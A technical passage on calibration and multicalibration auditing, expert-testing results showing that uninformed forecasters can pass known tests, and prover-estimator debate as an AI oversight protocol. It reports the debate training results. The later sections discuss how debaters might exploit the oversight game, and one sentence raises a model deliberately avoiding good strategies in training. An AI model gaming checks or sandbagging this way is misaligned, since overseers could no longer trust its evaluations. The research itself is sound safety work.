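The test for size $j$ queries the predictor about size $j-1$ and uses the answers to check the outcome. For the smallest size, the test can compute the count directly, so the predictor has to be right on nearly all of those cases. Its answers are then accurate enough for the next test to use, and so on up to the largest size. The full proof also corrects for occasional wrong answers. The predictor must therefore get the hardest counts right, even though each test needs little computation.

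Suppose the fastest known methods for counting cliques are the best possible. Then for cliques of size up to 30, there are 30 tests, each taking about $n^3$ steps, such that any predictor with a tolerance of $1/3000$ needs about $n^{10\omega}$ steps, where $\omega$ is the exponent of the fastest way to multiply matrices. This exponent is at least 2, and *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists an OpenAI result from October 2026 that lowers the upper bound to 2.25. The predictor therefore needs between about $n^{20}$ and $n^{22.5}$ steps.

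One argument for the assumption no longer holds. Dwork and colleagues noted that a much faster way to find cliques would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logical puzzles. Fortnow (2026) mentions in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that an algorithm has since refuted that hypothesis. The refutation does not by itself provide a faster way to find cliques, and a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, still described the search for a large clique as a problem where nobody can do much better than trying every group.

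Dwork and colleagues prove a second barrier under a milder assumption, that fast randomised programs cannot solve every problem solvable with a modest amount of memory. In that case, there are outcomes for which no fast predictor passes a modest number of fast query tests. This result is weaker because it needs a much smaller tolerance and because the outcomes are very hard to compute.

Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query the systems they audit, because queries allow much stronger tests than a record of past forecasts does, with the same computing power. A predictor that fails a query test is wrong somewhere, since a perfect one would pass. But for some outcomes every predictor that is fast enough to use will fail, so a failure doesn't prove that the developer could have done better.

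### The test that follows the sign of the error

No class can contain every test unless the predictor is perfect. Suppose a tester knows the true probabilities and can see the forecasts. Where the forecast is too low, the tester answers yes if the outcome is 1. Where it is too high, the tester answers yes if the outcome is 0. The weight $w(x)$ is then the sign of $p^*(x)-p(x)$, and the advantage is

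$$\mathbb E\big[(p^*(x)-p(x))\cdot\operatorname{sign}(p^*(x)-p(x))\big]=\mathbb E\,\big|p^*(x)-p(x)\big| ,$$

which is the predictor's average error. No other test has a larger advantage, because no weight exceeds 1 in size. So if a predictor is off by 0.2 on average, some test has an advantage of exactly 0.2, and the guarantee at any smaller tolerance depends on leaving that test out of the class.

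For example, let the context contain a fair random bit, and let the outcome always equal that bit. A predictor that says 0.5 for every case is calibrated, because half of all outcomes are 1. On the test "the bit is 1", which picks half of the cases, every forecast is 0.5 too low, so the bias is $\frac12\times\frac12=\frac14$ per case. In the language of yes and no:

| The test answers yes if | Real data | Simulated data | Advantage |
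|---|---|---|---|
| the outcome is 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| the bit and the outcome are both 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| the outcome equals the bit | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last row is the sign test, and its advantage equals the average error of 0.5.

This predictor receives the bit, unlike the forecaster in the sealed-envelope example. It could therefore have made perfect forecasts, so failing the test exposes a real fault.

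Now suppose the outcome is a scrambled function of the context that no fast program can guess better than a coin toss. The predictor's average error is still 0.5, and the sign test still has an advantage of 0.5, but no fast program can run that test. For a class of fast tests, always predicting 0.5 is as good as predicting the true probabilities. Inspecting the predictor wouldn't help a tester here either, because it reveals only $p(x)$, and running the sign test also requires knowing whether $p^*(x)$ is above or below $p(x)$.

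### Checking someone else's predictor

A developer who follows the repair procedure knows that no test in the class succeeds, because the last step ran all of them. But the class is often too large to run every test, so the developer searches only part of it. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) therefore distinguishes the tests that an auditor explored during training from the class on which the finished predictor is multicalibrated. If a search finds nothing more to repair, the developer still learns little about groups the search could not have found.

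An outside auditor has to measure the error of a finished predictor, which can be harder than training a good one. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, compares the two tasks for someone who has a "group finder", a program that takes a list of weighted records and returns the group in the class with the largest total weight. A learner can produce a multicalibrated predictor with a polynomial number of calls to such a program. But for some classes, estimating the multicalibration error of a given predictor is NP-hard, even to within a certain constant factor.

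Okoroafor shows that checking multicalibration can be hard even when the learning problem over the groups is easy, since the group finder in the hard examples runs in linear time. This goes further than the hardness result of Kearns and colleagues for subgroups.

The difficulty comes from the absolute values in the multicalibration error. The group finder can maximise a plain sum, so the auditor must first guess, for each forecast value, whether the bias on the worst group is positive or negative. With $m$ forecast values there are $2^m$ sign patterns. The proof turns this guess into the well-known hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run from one side to the other. Each forecast value stands for a point, and its sign determines which side the point is on.

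A learner can avoid searching for the worst sign pattern because it chooses the forecasts. It keeps the biases along a short list of fixed patterns small enough that the error cannot be large along any other pattern. An auditor has to test whatever forecasts the developer chose.

Auditors still have several options, here for a predictor with 20 forecast values:

| Method | Calls to the group finder | What the auditor learns |
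|---|---|---|
| Try every sign pattern | about a million | the multicalibration error |
| Try a fixed list of sign patterns | fewer than 80 | the error to within a factor of about 4.5 |
| Find the worst group separately for each forecast value | 40 | the "swap" error, which is 1 to 20 times the multicalibration error |

All three results are also subject to sampling error. The third method suits an auditor who wants to approve a predictor, because a small swap error guarantees a small multicalibration error. A large swap error may be a false alarm, since it can combine small faults in 20 groups. The auditor could also ask the developer to round all forecasts to ten values, which reduces the first method to 1,024 calls. The result then applies to the rounded forecasts, so people should use those.

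Rejecting a predictor is much easier than showing that no bad group exists. An auditor who suspects a particular group only has to compute the predictor's error on that group, using new records.

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) suggests a way to find a group on which multicalibration fails. The auditor trains a second model to predict the predictor's actual loss and compares it with the predictor's own estimate. For squared error, that estimate is $p(1-p)$, the expected error if the forecast $p$ is right, which is 0.0475 for a forecast of 5 percent. If the second model does better than this estimate, it leads to such a group. For instance, if half the changes in some group break something and the forecasts there are all 5 percent, the average squared error on the group is about 0.45 instead of 0.0475. But the method misses some faults. At a forecast of 0.5 the squared error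 is 0.25 whatever the outcome, so the second model could not improve on the estimate of the predictor that ignores the bit, and the auditor would not detect its fault.

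## What does passing show when the forecaster knew the test first?

Passing a known test shows that the forecasts fit that test, but not that the forecaster knows anything about the outcomes, because a forecaster who knows nothing can prepare well enough to pass many tests. Economists call this problem expert testing, and *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys the research on it. The tester first announces a test, and the forecaster then decides how to forecast. An informed forecaster knows the true probabilities and reports them, while an uninformed one knows only the test and wants to pass. The tester applies the test after the outcomes arrive.

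### Cancelling past errors

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, start with a test that compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain. After some minimum number of days, the tester rejects the forecaster if the two differ by more than a set margin. An uninformed forecaster can pass with a simple rule:

- If the total bias so far is zero, as on the first day, forecast 0.5.
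- If the bias is positive (too much rain), forecast 1.
- If the bias is negative, forecast 0.

If it rains on the first day, the bias is $+0.5$, so the next forecast is 1. If it rains again, the bias stays at $+0.5$, and if the second day is dry, the bias falls to $-0.5$. From the first day on, the bias is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, whatever the weather. After 100 days, the average forecast is within 0.005 of the frequency of rain. If the weather were a fair coin toss, a forecaster who knew this and said 0.5 every day would typically be off by ten times as much.

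The bias is $+0.5$ exactly when the last day was wet, so the rule forecasts with certainty that tomorrow will be like today. If wet and dry days alternate, every forecast after the first is as wrong as possible, yet the forecaster still passes the test.

### Why a harder test does not help

Perhaps the tester only needs a better test. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that this won't work if the test has two properties:

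- **It rarely rejects the truth.** Whatever process generates the outcomes, the test rejects a forecaster who reports the true probabilities with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
- **It uses only forecasts actually made.** The verdict depends on the outcomes so far and the forecasts given along the way, not on what the forecaster would have said if the weather had been different.

A theory is a rule that gives a forecast after every possible history. For any $\delta>0$, a forecaster who knows the test can draw a theory at random so that, on every sequence of outcomes, the test rejects it with probability at most $\varepsilon+\delta$. Economists call such a test manipulable. The result covers both Foster and Vohra's calibration test and tests on countably many subsequences, and it holds however long the record grows.

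The proof uses a minimax argument, as the algorithm for a list of tests did, but applies it to whole sequences instead of single rounds:

1. Set up a game in which the adversary picks an infinite sequence of outcomes and the forecaster picks a theory. The forecaster wins if the test never rejects the theory.
2. Suppose the adversary has to move first and announce the probabilities with which it will draw its sequence. Those probabilities are themselves a theory. The forecaster announces that theory and wins with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, because the test rarely rejects the truth.
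3. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster can do almost as well by moving first. Some random choice of theory therefore wins with probability at least $1-\varepsilon-\delta$ against every sequence.

Foster and Vohra say the result holds because the adversary gains nothing by randomising, since a lottery over probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. The minimax theorem also needs a kind of continuity. Restricting the test to forecasts actually made provides this, because each rejection then depends on only finitely many forecasts. The adversary in this game does not see the forecasts as they are made, so it is weaker than the adaptive adversary in the calibration theorems.

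This proof does not show what the forecasts look like, but Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, gives an example where they are easy to write down. The benchmark is a fair coin, which gives every ten-day sequence of weather a probability of 1/1024. To pass, the forecaster must give the sequence that occurs a higher probability than that. An uninformed forecaster picks one of the 1,024 possible sequences at random, rules it out, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1023. This beats the coin unless the excluded sequence occurs, so the forecaster passes with probability 1023/1024. A forecaster who knows that the weather follows the coin's probabilities and reports them always fails, because a tie does not count as a pass.

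Penalties don't keep uninformed forecasters away either. Suppose the tester pays 10 for a theory, charges 100 if the test rejects it, and uses a test with $\varepsilon=0.05$. An informed forecaster expects to pay at most 5 in penalties, and an uninformed one expects to pay barely more than 5 even in the worst case, so both accept the offer. A penalty of more than 200 could deter the uninformed forecaster, but it could also deter an informed one whose true theory has a 5 percent chance of failing the test. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, find that payments can separate real experts from uninformed forecasters if the experts can do further research. Their expert starts with the best current beliefs about the process, not the true probabilities.

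### Ruling out some theories in advance

A test can catch uninformed forecasters if it rules out some theories in advance. Suppose the tester accepts only forecasts of 0.1 or 0.9 and requires the outcome forecast as more likely to occur on at least 70 of 100 days. If the true probabilities are all 0.1 or 0.9, an informed forecaster is right on about 90 days and almost certainly passes.

If the adversary tosses a fair coin each day to decide whether the chance of rain is 0.1 or 0.9, the weather is also a fair coin toss to an uninformed forecaster. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 will be right on about 50 days, and the chance of being right on at least 70 is about 1 in 25,000. That chance is an average over all the patterns of 0.1 and 0.9 the adversary could produce, so for at least one pattern the forecaster's chance of passing is no higher than this average.

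The minimax proof fails here at step 2 because the adversary's mixture is a fair coin and the forecaster isn't allowed to forecast 0.5. Pomatto proves that, in general, a tester can separate informed from uninformed forecasters within a class of theories exactly when some average of those theories is far from every theory in the class. By contrast, Olszewski and Sandroni show that their theorem still holds if the forecasts may take any value between, say, 0.1 and 0.9.

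This requires the tester to know something about the weather already. If the true chance of rain is sometimes 0.5, the test rejects forecasters whose probabilities are correct.

### Keeping the test secret

The theorem also assumes that the forecaster knows the test, or at least the distribution from which the tester draws it. In Lehrer's setting, an inspector gains nothing by drawing a test at random from a known distribution. Foster and Vohra explain that this is because the forecaster can treat the random draw as a single test that rarely rejects the truth.

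Secrecy can help if the forecaster can't anticipate the odds. For example, the tester might write down one sequence of rainy and dry days for the next ten days. The forecaster fails only if that sequence occurs and the forecasts gave it a probability below 5 percent, so a forecaster who gives the true probabilities fails less than 5 percent of the time. A forecaster who knows the sequence can give it 5 percent and be certain to pass, but one who doesn't know it can give 5 percent or more to at most 20 of the 1,024 possible sequences. So however the forecaster randomises, there is some sequence that would make the forecaster fail at least 98 percent of the time if the tester wrote it down and it occurred.

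Olszewski and Sandroni use tests like this to show that no random choice of theories can pass every test with their two properties. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008), they let the tester and the forecaster move at the same time and find that the game may have no equilibrium. Whoever correctly anticipates the other has the advantage.

The tester in the example also has to anticipate the weather. Suppose the tester draws the sequence at random, with every sequence equally likely. If the weather doesn't depend on the draw, the chance that it matches the drawn sequence is 1 in 1,024, so the forecaster nearly always passes. If someone could make the weather follow the drawn sequence, the forecaster would fail at least 98 percent of the time. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, prove a similar contrast for a random test on an unlimited record. So choosing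 a test secretly at random achieves little if the weather can't react to the draw, though it can look powerful if one imagines the worst weather for each test separately.

### Asking for the whole theory

A tester can avoid the theorem's conclusion by requiring the forecaster's complete theory before the first day. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg proved in 2006 that this can work, but their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, an extra axiom about infinite sets. In a 2009 paper, Olszewski and Sandroni constructed an explicit test without that axiom. Their test compares the outcomes with an infinite list of reference sequences, but a version with only one sequence, in which it never rains, illustrates the idea.

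For each theory, the tester finds the first day $t$ such that

$$P(\text{dry up to and including day } t,\ \text{then rain at some later time})\le 0.01 .$$

Such a day always exists, because this probability shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. The tester rejects the theory if the first rain comes after day $t$. If the theory is true, the tester rejects it with probability at most 1 percent.

An uninformed forecaster can draw a theory at random, and each theory has its own $t$. Since every $t$ is finite, there is a day $T$ that is later than $t$ with probability at least 99 percent. If the first rain comes on day $T$, the forecaster fails with at least that probability. No random choice of theories therefore passes with high probability on every sequence, so the test is not manipulable.

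Two theories show why the tester needs more than the forecasts actually made. Both assign a 0.1 percent chance of rain to each of the first 100 days, as long as it stays dry. After 100 dry days, theory A assigns zero chance of rain to every later day, while theory B stays at 0.1 percent. The value of $t$ is 90 for A and about 4,600 for B. If the first rain comes on day 95, the tester rejects A but not B, although both gave the same forecasts up to then. The theories differ only in their forecasts after 100 dry days, which were never made because it rained on day 95.

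A forecaster that is a frozen program can meet this demand by giving the tester its code, which the tester can run on any history. But the test may take a very long time to reject anyone. Against the one-sequence version, an uninformed forecaster can announce a theory that gives a 2 percent chance that the first rain comes after more than a million days. The tester can't reject that theory within the first million days. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* proves a similar result for every test that rarely rejects the truth, even when the forecaster gives a complete theory. An uninformed forecaster can be almost sure of avoiding rejection for any number of days chosen in advance.

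For any given probability distribution over the weather, the forecaster can also make the total probability of the sequences on which it fails as small as desired. Olszewski and Sandroni therefore claim only that their test can reject an uninformed forecaster, not that it probably will.

### Comparing forecasters

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, test several forecasters at once, using only the forecasts they actually made. Their cross-calibration test groups days by what each forecaster said. If one forecaster keeps saying 40 percent on days when another says 30 percent, the frequency of rain on those days can't match both, so at least one must fail.

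An informed forecaster passes this test with probability one, whatever the other forecasters do. An uninformed forecaster competing against an informed one fails with probability one for all true processes outside a "category one" set. Such a set is small in a topological sense, but not necessarily improbable.

If nobody is informed, a slightly stricter version of the test prevents any two forecasters from both passing, except on a similarly small set of outcome sequences. The stricter version can reject some informed forecasters, and it works only if the forecasters can't coordinate their random draws. A single uninformed forecaster who knows how the others choose their forecasts can still pass.

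The forecasters must also announce their numbers at the same time, so "days on which the other forecaster says 30 percent" is a hidden test. If one forecaster could see the other's number first, it would be part of the context, and the multicalibration theorems would apply.

The order of moves matters in a similar way when the tester compares decisions instead of forecasts. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) considers a government and an opposition that each recommend an action, where the public sees only the result of the government's choice. A test that averages a score over the rounds can identify the better-informed side if both choose at the same time, but in general no such test can if one responds to the other. Even with simultaneous choices between two options, the government chooses in order to pass. As a result, a test that identifies the better-informed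 side can't guarantee more than half the welfare that the best decisions would bring, and choosing at random already achieves half.

### Can an uninformed forecaster do the computation?

The minimax proof doesn't limit the forecaster's computing time. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, show that such a limit can matter. For any limit, they construct a test that takes somewhat more time to run and rarely rejects a forecaster who gives the true probabilities. They also construct a sequence of outcomes on which every forecaster within the limit eventually fails the test.

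They also describe a fast test that an uninformed forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers. The wet and dry days encode a number, followed by a list of possible factors. The forecaster fails only if the list is the correct prime factorisation and, once the number was known, the forecasts gave that list a probability below $\varepsilon$. An informed forecaster rarely fails, because the correct list rarely appears when its true probability is below $\varepsilon$.

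To pass, an uninformed forecaster has to give the correct list of factors enough probability after any number. Anyone could then use the forecaster to factor a number by entering it, drawing the following digits with the forecast probabilities, and multiplying the listed factors to check the result. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, this takes about 20 attempts on average. Fortnow and Vohra considered a fast method of factoring unlikely, and much commercial encryption depends on no such method existing. A more elaborate test of theirs requires the forecaster to solve any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory.

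In *Can theories be tested?*, Chung, Lui and Pass (2013) reach a less encouraging conclusion for testers. They consider outcomes generated by a polynomial-time program, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. With such outcomes, for every polynomial-time test that informed forecasters pass, some uninformed polynomial-time forecaster also passes with high probability.

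This fits with Fortnow and Vohra's result about time limits, because the forecaster may take longer than the limit the tester designed the test for. The factoring test is no counterexample either, as long as factoring is hard. A fast program can pick two large primes and output their product, then the primes. But even someone who knows how the program works can't quickly recover the primes from the product, so a forecaster with ordinary computing power would fail the test even if it understood the process.

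These barriers give an overseer little protection in practice because they apply to specially built tests. Fast procedures already exist for passing calibration tests and tests on a manageable list of groups.

### Who can rely on forecasts that pass?

Suppose a tester thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be informed or uninformed, and that an uninformed one would prepare for the test. If each would pass about 95 percent of the time, a pass leaves the odds at about even. A pass does help rule out forecasters who neither know the weather nor prepare.

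A pass can still be valuable to someone who uses the forecasts, because they do have the property that the test checks, even if they are far from the true probabilities. Olszewski and Sandroni note in their 2009 paper that the manipulability of calibration is good news for a forecaster who aims to be calibrated.

Suppose an insurer takes daily forecasts from the forecaster who always says that tomorrow will be like today, and uses them as prices for a policy that pays 1 if it rains. If a customer buys the policy every day, the insurer's total gain or loss never exceeds 0.5, however long this goes on and whatever the weather.

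The same forecasts can ruin the insurer if customers may choose which days to insure. When wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, the price is 0 before every wet day after the first. Customers who buy only at that price pay nothing and collect 49 over the first 100 days. The insurer needs calibrated forecasts if customers decide by price, and forecasts calibrated for each wind direction if they also look at the wind. An uninformed forecaster can supply either kind if the insurer says in advance which it needs.

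## What does prover-estimator debate assume about a tester that learns?

Prover-estimator debate assumes that the tester stays fixed while the forecaster adapts to it. The protocol is a form of AI debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer too complex for a human to check, and the human judges only one small piece of the argument. In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a prover gives an answer and splits the case for it into subclaims, and an estimator gives each subclaim a probability. The estimator is the forecaster, and the prover, which is rewarded for errors in the probabilities, is the tester.

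### How a debate runs

The prover first answers yes or no to the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover receives a small initial reward, which is larger the more probability the estimator puts on the prover's answer. Each round then has four steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability $p$ for the current claim is too low ($s=1$), too high ($s=-1$) or about right ($s=0$), and splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
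2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on the answers to the subclaims before it.
3. The protocol draws answers from those probabilities and combines them by an agreed rule, such as a majority vote, into a result $m$ of 0 or 1. The prover gains $s(m-p)$ times the stake for the round.
4. The prover picks one subclaim to contest, and this becomes the current claim.

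After the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the verdict replaces $m$. The stakes grow each round, and the game is zero-sum between the prover and the estimator.

The gain $s(m-p)$ is the same bet that Sceptic makes in Vovk and Shafer's game. Sceptic must announce its bet before the forecast, whereas the prover sees the probabilities first. But the prover's reaction is a function of those probabilities, so an estimator that can run the prover can compute the reaction in advance.

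The protocol is meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose the prover says that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. The prover divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A fast test shows both sides that the number is not prime, but neither can find the factor. In older forms of debate, the opponent has to name the range that contains it and can only guess.

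The estimator avoids guessing by giving each range a 90 percent chance of being empty and linking the outcomes so that exactly one range always fails. The result $m$ is then always "not prime", which agrees with the estimator's forecast for the whole claim. If the ten outcomes were independent, all the ranges would be empty 35 percent of the time. If the prover contests a range and says 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so its average gain is zero.

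### For every prover, an estimator

The soundness theorem limits what a prover can earn by lying. Let $w$ be the stake on the initial answer, $d$ the number of rounds and $n$ the length of the question in bits. For every prover in a given class, and every tolerance $\eta>0$, there is an estimator such that

$$\mathbb E[\text{prover's reward}]\ \le\ w\cdot\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]+\eta .$$

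The average is over a fixed distribution of questions. In this statement, the prover comes before the estimator, so the estimator may depend on the prover. The calibration theorems reverse this order, so the same forecaster works against every adversary.

The estimator in the theorem is a circuit with on the order of

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

gates, and each gate may call the prover. (The headline version of the theorem has $2^{2q}$, but the last step of the proof, where the estimator writes out a probability for every combination of answers, costs another factor of $2^q$.) The bound doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are, and that is its main attraction. It is still large. With five subclaims per round, three rounds, a question of 1,000 bits, $w=1/16$ and $\eta$ a tenth of that, it comes to about 38 trillion gates, ignoring constants. The full tree of subclaims has only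 125 leaves, which a human could simply check. Any saving appears in much deeper debates.

Access to the prover matters as much as size. Irving explains in the comments on the summary that the two debaters should be the same model or similar models, so that the estimator knows what the prover knows. A much stronger prover could find arguments that the estimator cannot defend against, in which case the theorem would not apply.

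### A construction that nobody can run

The proof builds the estimator by repairing one version after another, much as Dwork and colleagues built a predictor that passes tests of itself. At each round of the debate, the estimator needs a distribution $h$ over the $2^q$ possible patterns of answers. The distribution $g$ puts all its weight on the true pattern. Each test is a small program that can call the prover and gives every pattern a number between $-1$ and $1$. Its advantage is again the gap between its average on true answers and its average on simulated answers, here drawn from $h$.

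The procedure starts with $h$ uniform. If some test $f$ has an advantage of at least $\delta$, the procedure adds $\frac{\delta}{2^q}f$ to $h$, which gives more weight to the patterns that $f$ rates highly, and then moves to the nearest valid distribution. As with Dwork and colleagues' repairs, every step brings $h$ closer to the truth by at least a fixed amount, so the steps must end. With $2^q$ patterns instead of two outcomes, it takes at most $2^q/\delta^2$ steps, or 3,200 for five subclaims and $\delta=0.1$. The published proof uses online gradient descent with shrinking steps and gets a bound of the same order.

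Measuring an advantage requires the true answers. Dwork and colleagues' developer had records of real outcomes to measure against. In prover-estimator debate, some subclaims, such as which range contains the factor, can't be settled in a reasonable time, so nobody can carry out the steps. The argument shows that a small circuit with the right behaviour exists but gives no practical way to find it. Training would have to find it another way, and Jacob Pfau, in the discussion of the summary, raised the possibility that the mere existence of such circuits is too weak to matter in practice.

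### Which step needs a fixed prover?

The repair argument handles a whole family of tests at once, in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the family's size. So why not include every possible prover's tests and get one estimator for all provers?

This works for the estimator's first forecast because the questions come from a fixed distribution that no prover influences. A single initial forecast can therefore pass the tests of every prover in the class.

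It breaks down one round later, when the estimator's inputs start to include subclaims that the prover wrote and a branch that the prover picked. The argument controls averages over these inputs, and the proof takes their distribution from the fixed prover and the part of the estimator already built for the earlier rounds. A different prover produces a different distribution, under which an average that was small can be large.

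Suppose 100 different subclaims can come up, and the estimator's probability is off by 0.5 on number 37 and correct on the rest. If the prover raises all 100 equally often, the test "number 37" has an advantage of $0.5/100=0.005$, which is within the tolerance of 0.01, so the estimator passes. If the prover learns to raise number 37 every time, the same test has an advantage of 0.5. The test was already in the family, and the prover changed how often it applies.

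The guarantee therefore still holds under some kinds of learning. If the prover keeps raising and contesting the same subclaims, and learns only when to call a probability too high or too low, a large enough family already covers its new bets. If it learns which subclaims to write or which branch to follow, the guarantee does not hold until the estimator has adapted.

In the calibration proofs, the minimax theorem reversed the order of moves and gave a single randomising forecaster that works against every adversary. Using the theorem here would require, for each random mixture of provers, an estimator that does well against it. Such an estimator would have to judge from the subclaims which provers probably wrote them. The direct way is to run every candidate, which is infeasible if the candidates are all possible settings of a neural network's weights. There may be a way that takes less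 computation, but the soundness theorem doesn't provide one.

### Stability, and how the revision corrected it

A protocol could be sound just by never rewarding the prover. This one also has to reward a prover that tells the truth, which requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors on the subclaims cause only a small error on the claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that if stability fails, the protocol may stop being useful, but the prover still gains nothing by lying.

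Their 2025 summary describes a strict form of the condition, in which a probability of 90 percent for each subclaim should give something like 95 percent for the claim. Suppose a conclusion is accepted if a majority of five studies support it, and four do. The estimator gives each of those four a 90 percent chance of holding up, and it is right about the fifth. If the four can fail independently, the conclusion fails about 5 percent of the time, half the 10 percent failure rate of each study.

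But the estimator may link its probabilities, as it did with the ten ranges. It can make the studies fail in pairs, with each pair equally likely. Each study still holds up 90 percent of the time, but the conclusion fails 20 percent of the time. The original condition excluded this case because it covered only estimators whose probability for each study was nearly right whatever had happened to the earlier studies.

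The proofs in the July 2026 revision use a corrected condition that allows for linked errors. If every subclaim's overall probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the claim's probability must be within $\rho\,\varepsilon$, however the estimator links the errors. For the five studies, $\rho$ is 2. If the claim depends on the subclaims at all, $\rho$ is at least 1, because the estimator can always make the subclaims fail together. Errors may therefore grow from level to level, and the stakes have to grow by the same factor.

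A debate with one round and $\rho=2$ shows how this protects an honest prover. The stakes are $\frac14$ for the initial answer, $\frac12$ for the round and 1 for the human's verdict. The true answer is yes, and the estimator gives it a probability of 60 percent.

| | Honest estimator | Estimator says 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answer | 0.25 | $\frac14\times0.6=0.15$ |
| Round, with errors of 0.1 on the subclaims | 0 | at least $\frac12\times(0.8-0.6)=0.10$ |
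| Human's verdict on the contested subclaim | 0 | 0.10 |
| Prover's total | 0.25 | at least 0.35 |

The estimator could avoid the loss in the middle row by making errors of 0.2 on the subclaims, but it would then lose 0.2 on the last row, for the same total. Understating the truth always increases the estimator's total loss.

Beth Barnes, who described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, objected in the comments that the original condition ruled out any argument in which errors can pile up, such as a proof where every step has to be right. The corrected condition allows such arguments, but the honest prover's guaranteed reward can be so small that the training signal is easily lost in noise. With $d$ rounds, that reward is $1/\rho^{d+1}$ of the final stake. A claim that depends on ten steps all being correct has $\rho=10$, so after three rounds the reward is one ten-thousandth of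 the stake, compared with one sixteenth for the five studies.

One way to keep $\rho$ low is to back each judgment with many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority. Someone then has to show that the evidence is independent, which can't be done by asking the human judge more questions of the same kind.

### Letting the prover commit first

Prover-estimator debate addresses the fixed-prover problem by using a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as it can. The prover leads, so it must choose its strategy expecting the estimator to find the best reply, which is the situation the soundness theorem describes.

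Suppose a prover answers a share $\gamma$ of the questions wrongly. The best reply holds the prover's payoff to about $w(1-\gamma)$. The prover could earn at least $w(1-2\varepsilon)$ by telling the truth, where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance and $2\varepsilon$ allows for questions without a suitable argument. So a leading prover has no reason to be wrong much more often than $2\varepsilon$. With slack for an approximate equilibrium, the revised proof shows that $\gamma$ is below $5\varepsilon$, though the theorem still states $4\varepsilon$.

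The analysis so far does not cover two systems that learn at the same time. In the example with 100 subclaims, the estimator corrects number 37 while the prover moves on to number 52, and each update can undo the benefit of the previous one. The theorem shows that no fixed prover can keep profiting against the estimator's best reply to it, but it does not rule out a prover that profits indefinitely by staying ahead of the estimator. The designers therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always learns against something close to a best reply.

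An estimator using one of the online algorithms could cope with a tester that changes every round, but it would need to see the outcome of each forecast. In a debate, only the last claim gets a human verdict, and the feedback on every earlier forecast is drawn from the estimator's own later forecasts. In the prime-number example, an estimator could agree with everything the prover says. If the prover picks ranges at random, only one in $10^d$ debates of $d$ rounds ends at a false claim, so this estimator is almost perfectly calibrated on the verdicts it sees. Its forecasts also agree with one another, yet the prover collects the whole initial reward for a false answer.

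Whether training reaches the right equilibrium is a separate question. In 2025, the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched what a developer would have to show before relying on debate, starting with the claim that training has come close to a global equilibrium. The team's evidence is that such equilibria are quick to compute in games small enough to write out as a table. It calls this evidence weak because debate is not such a game, and ordinary gradient training might take far too long or get stuck. A model might also avoid good strategies on purpose so that training doesn't reinforce them. One check the team proposes is to freeze the prover, train the estimator further and see whether the prover's reward drops. This check fixes the prover before training the estimator, as the soundness theorem does, so it tests the estimator against one prover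 and doesn't show how it would do against the next.

### What happened when researchers trained it

Guan and Hou (2026) ran what they describe in *When Debate Fails* as the first full test of the protocol with reinforcement learning. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. The prover and the estimator both began as copies of a Llama model, which had 1 billion parameters in the first runs and 3 billion or 8 billion in later ones. The estimator learned in every iteration and the prover only in every fifth, in line with the advice about the leader and the follower. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge.

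Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60 percent with no upward trend, while the prover hardly changed from its starting point and mostly earned negative rewards. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little connection to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator assigned probabilities near 50 percent throughout.

Guan and Hou conclude that a model cannot automatically learn from incentives that are good in theory, and they regard the failure as structural, not a matter of scale. The second claim is hard to accept on this evidence. They list small models and shallow debates among the work's limits, and a model that cannot write relevant subclaims can't show what happens when it writes clever ones. They also trained the estimator to match the judge's labels on the subclaims instead of to win the game, which gave it direct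 access to answers that the theory assumes are unavailable. Because the prover barely changed, the experiment did not test the problem of a tester that learns, but it does show that an estimator can fail to calibrate even against a nearly fixed prover.

### A debater that need not know its opponent

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later protocol that removes the dependence on the prover altogether. The protocol still splits claims into subclaims, but the prover commits to a yes or no for each one. The second debater gives no probabilities and instead computes $\rho$ for the prover's answers. It wins immediately if $\rho$ exceeds an agreed limit, and otherwise picks a subclaim at random to pursue.

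Suppose the prover says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, and that a majority would be enough. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so the prover has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. A paper picked at random from the two thirds is therefore misreported with probability at least $\frac16\div\frac23=\frac14$, and $\rho$ is 4. If the prover instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single false report could create the majority. Then $\rho$ is 50, and the prover loses because its argument is too fragile.

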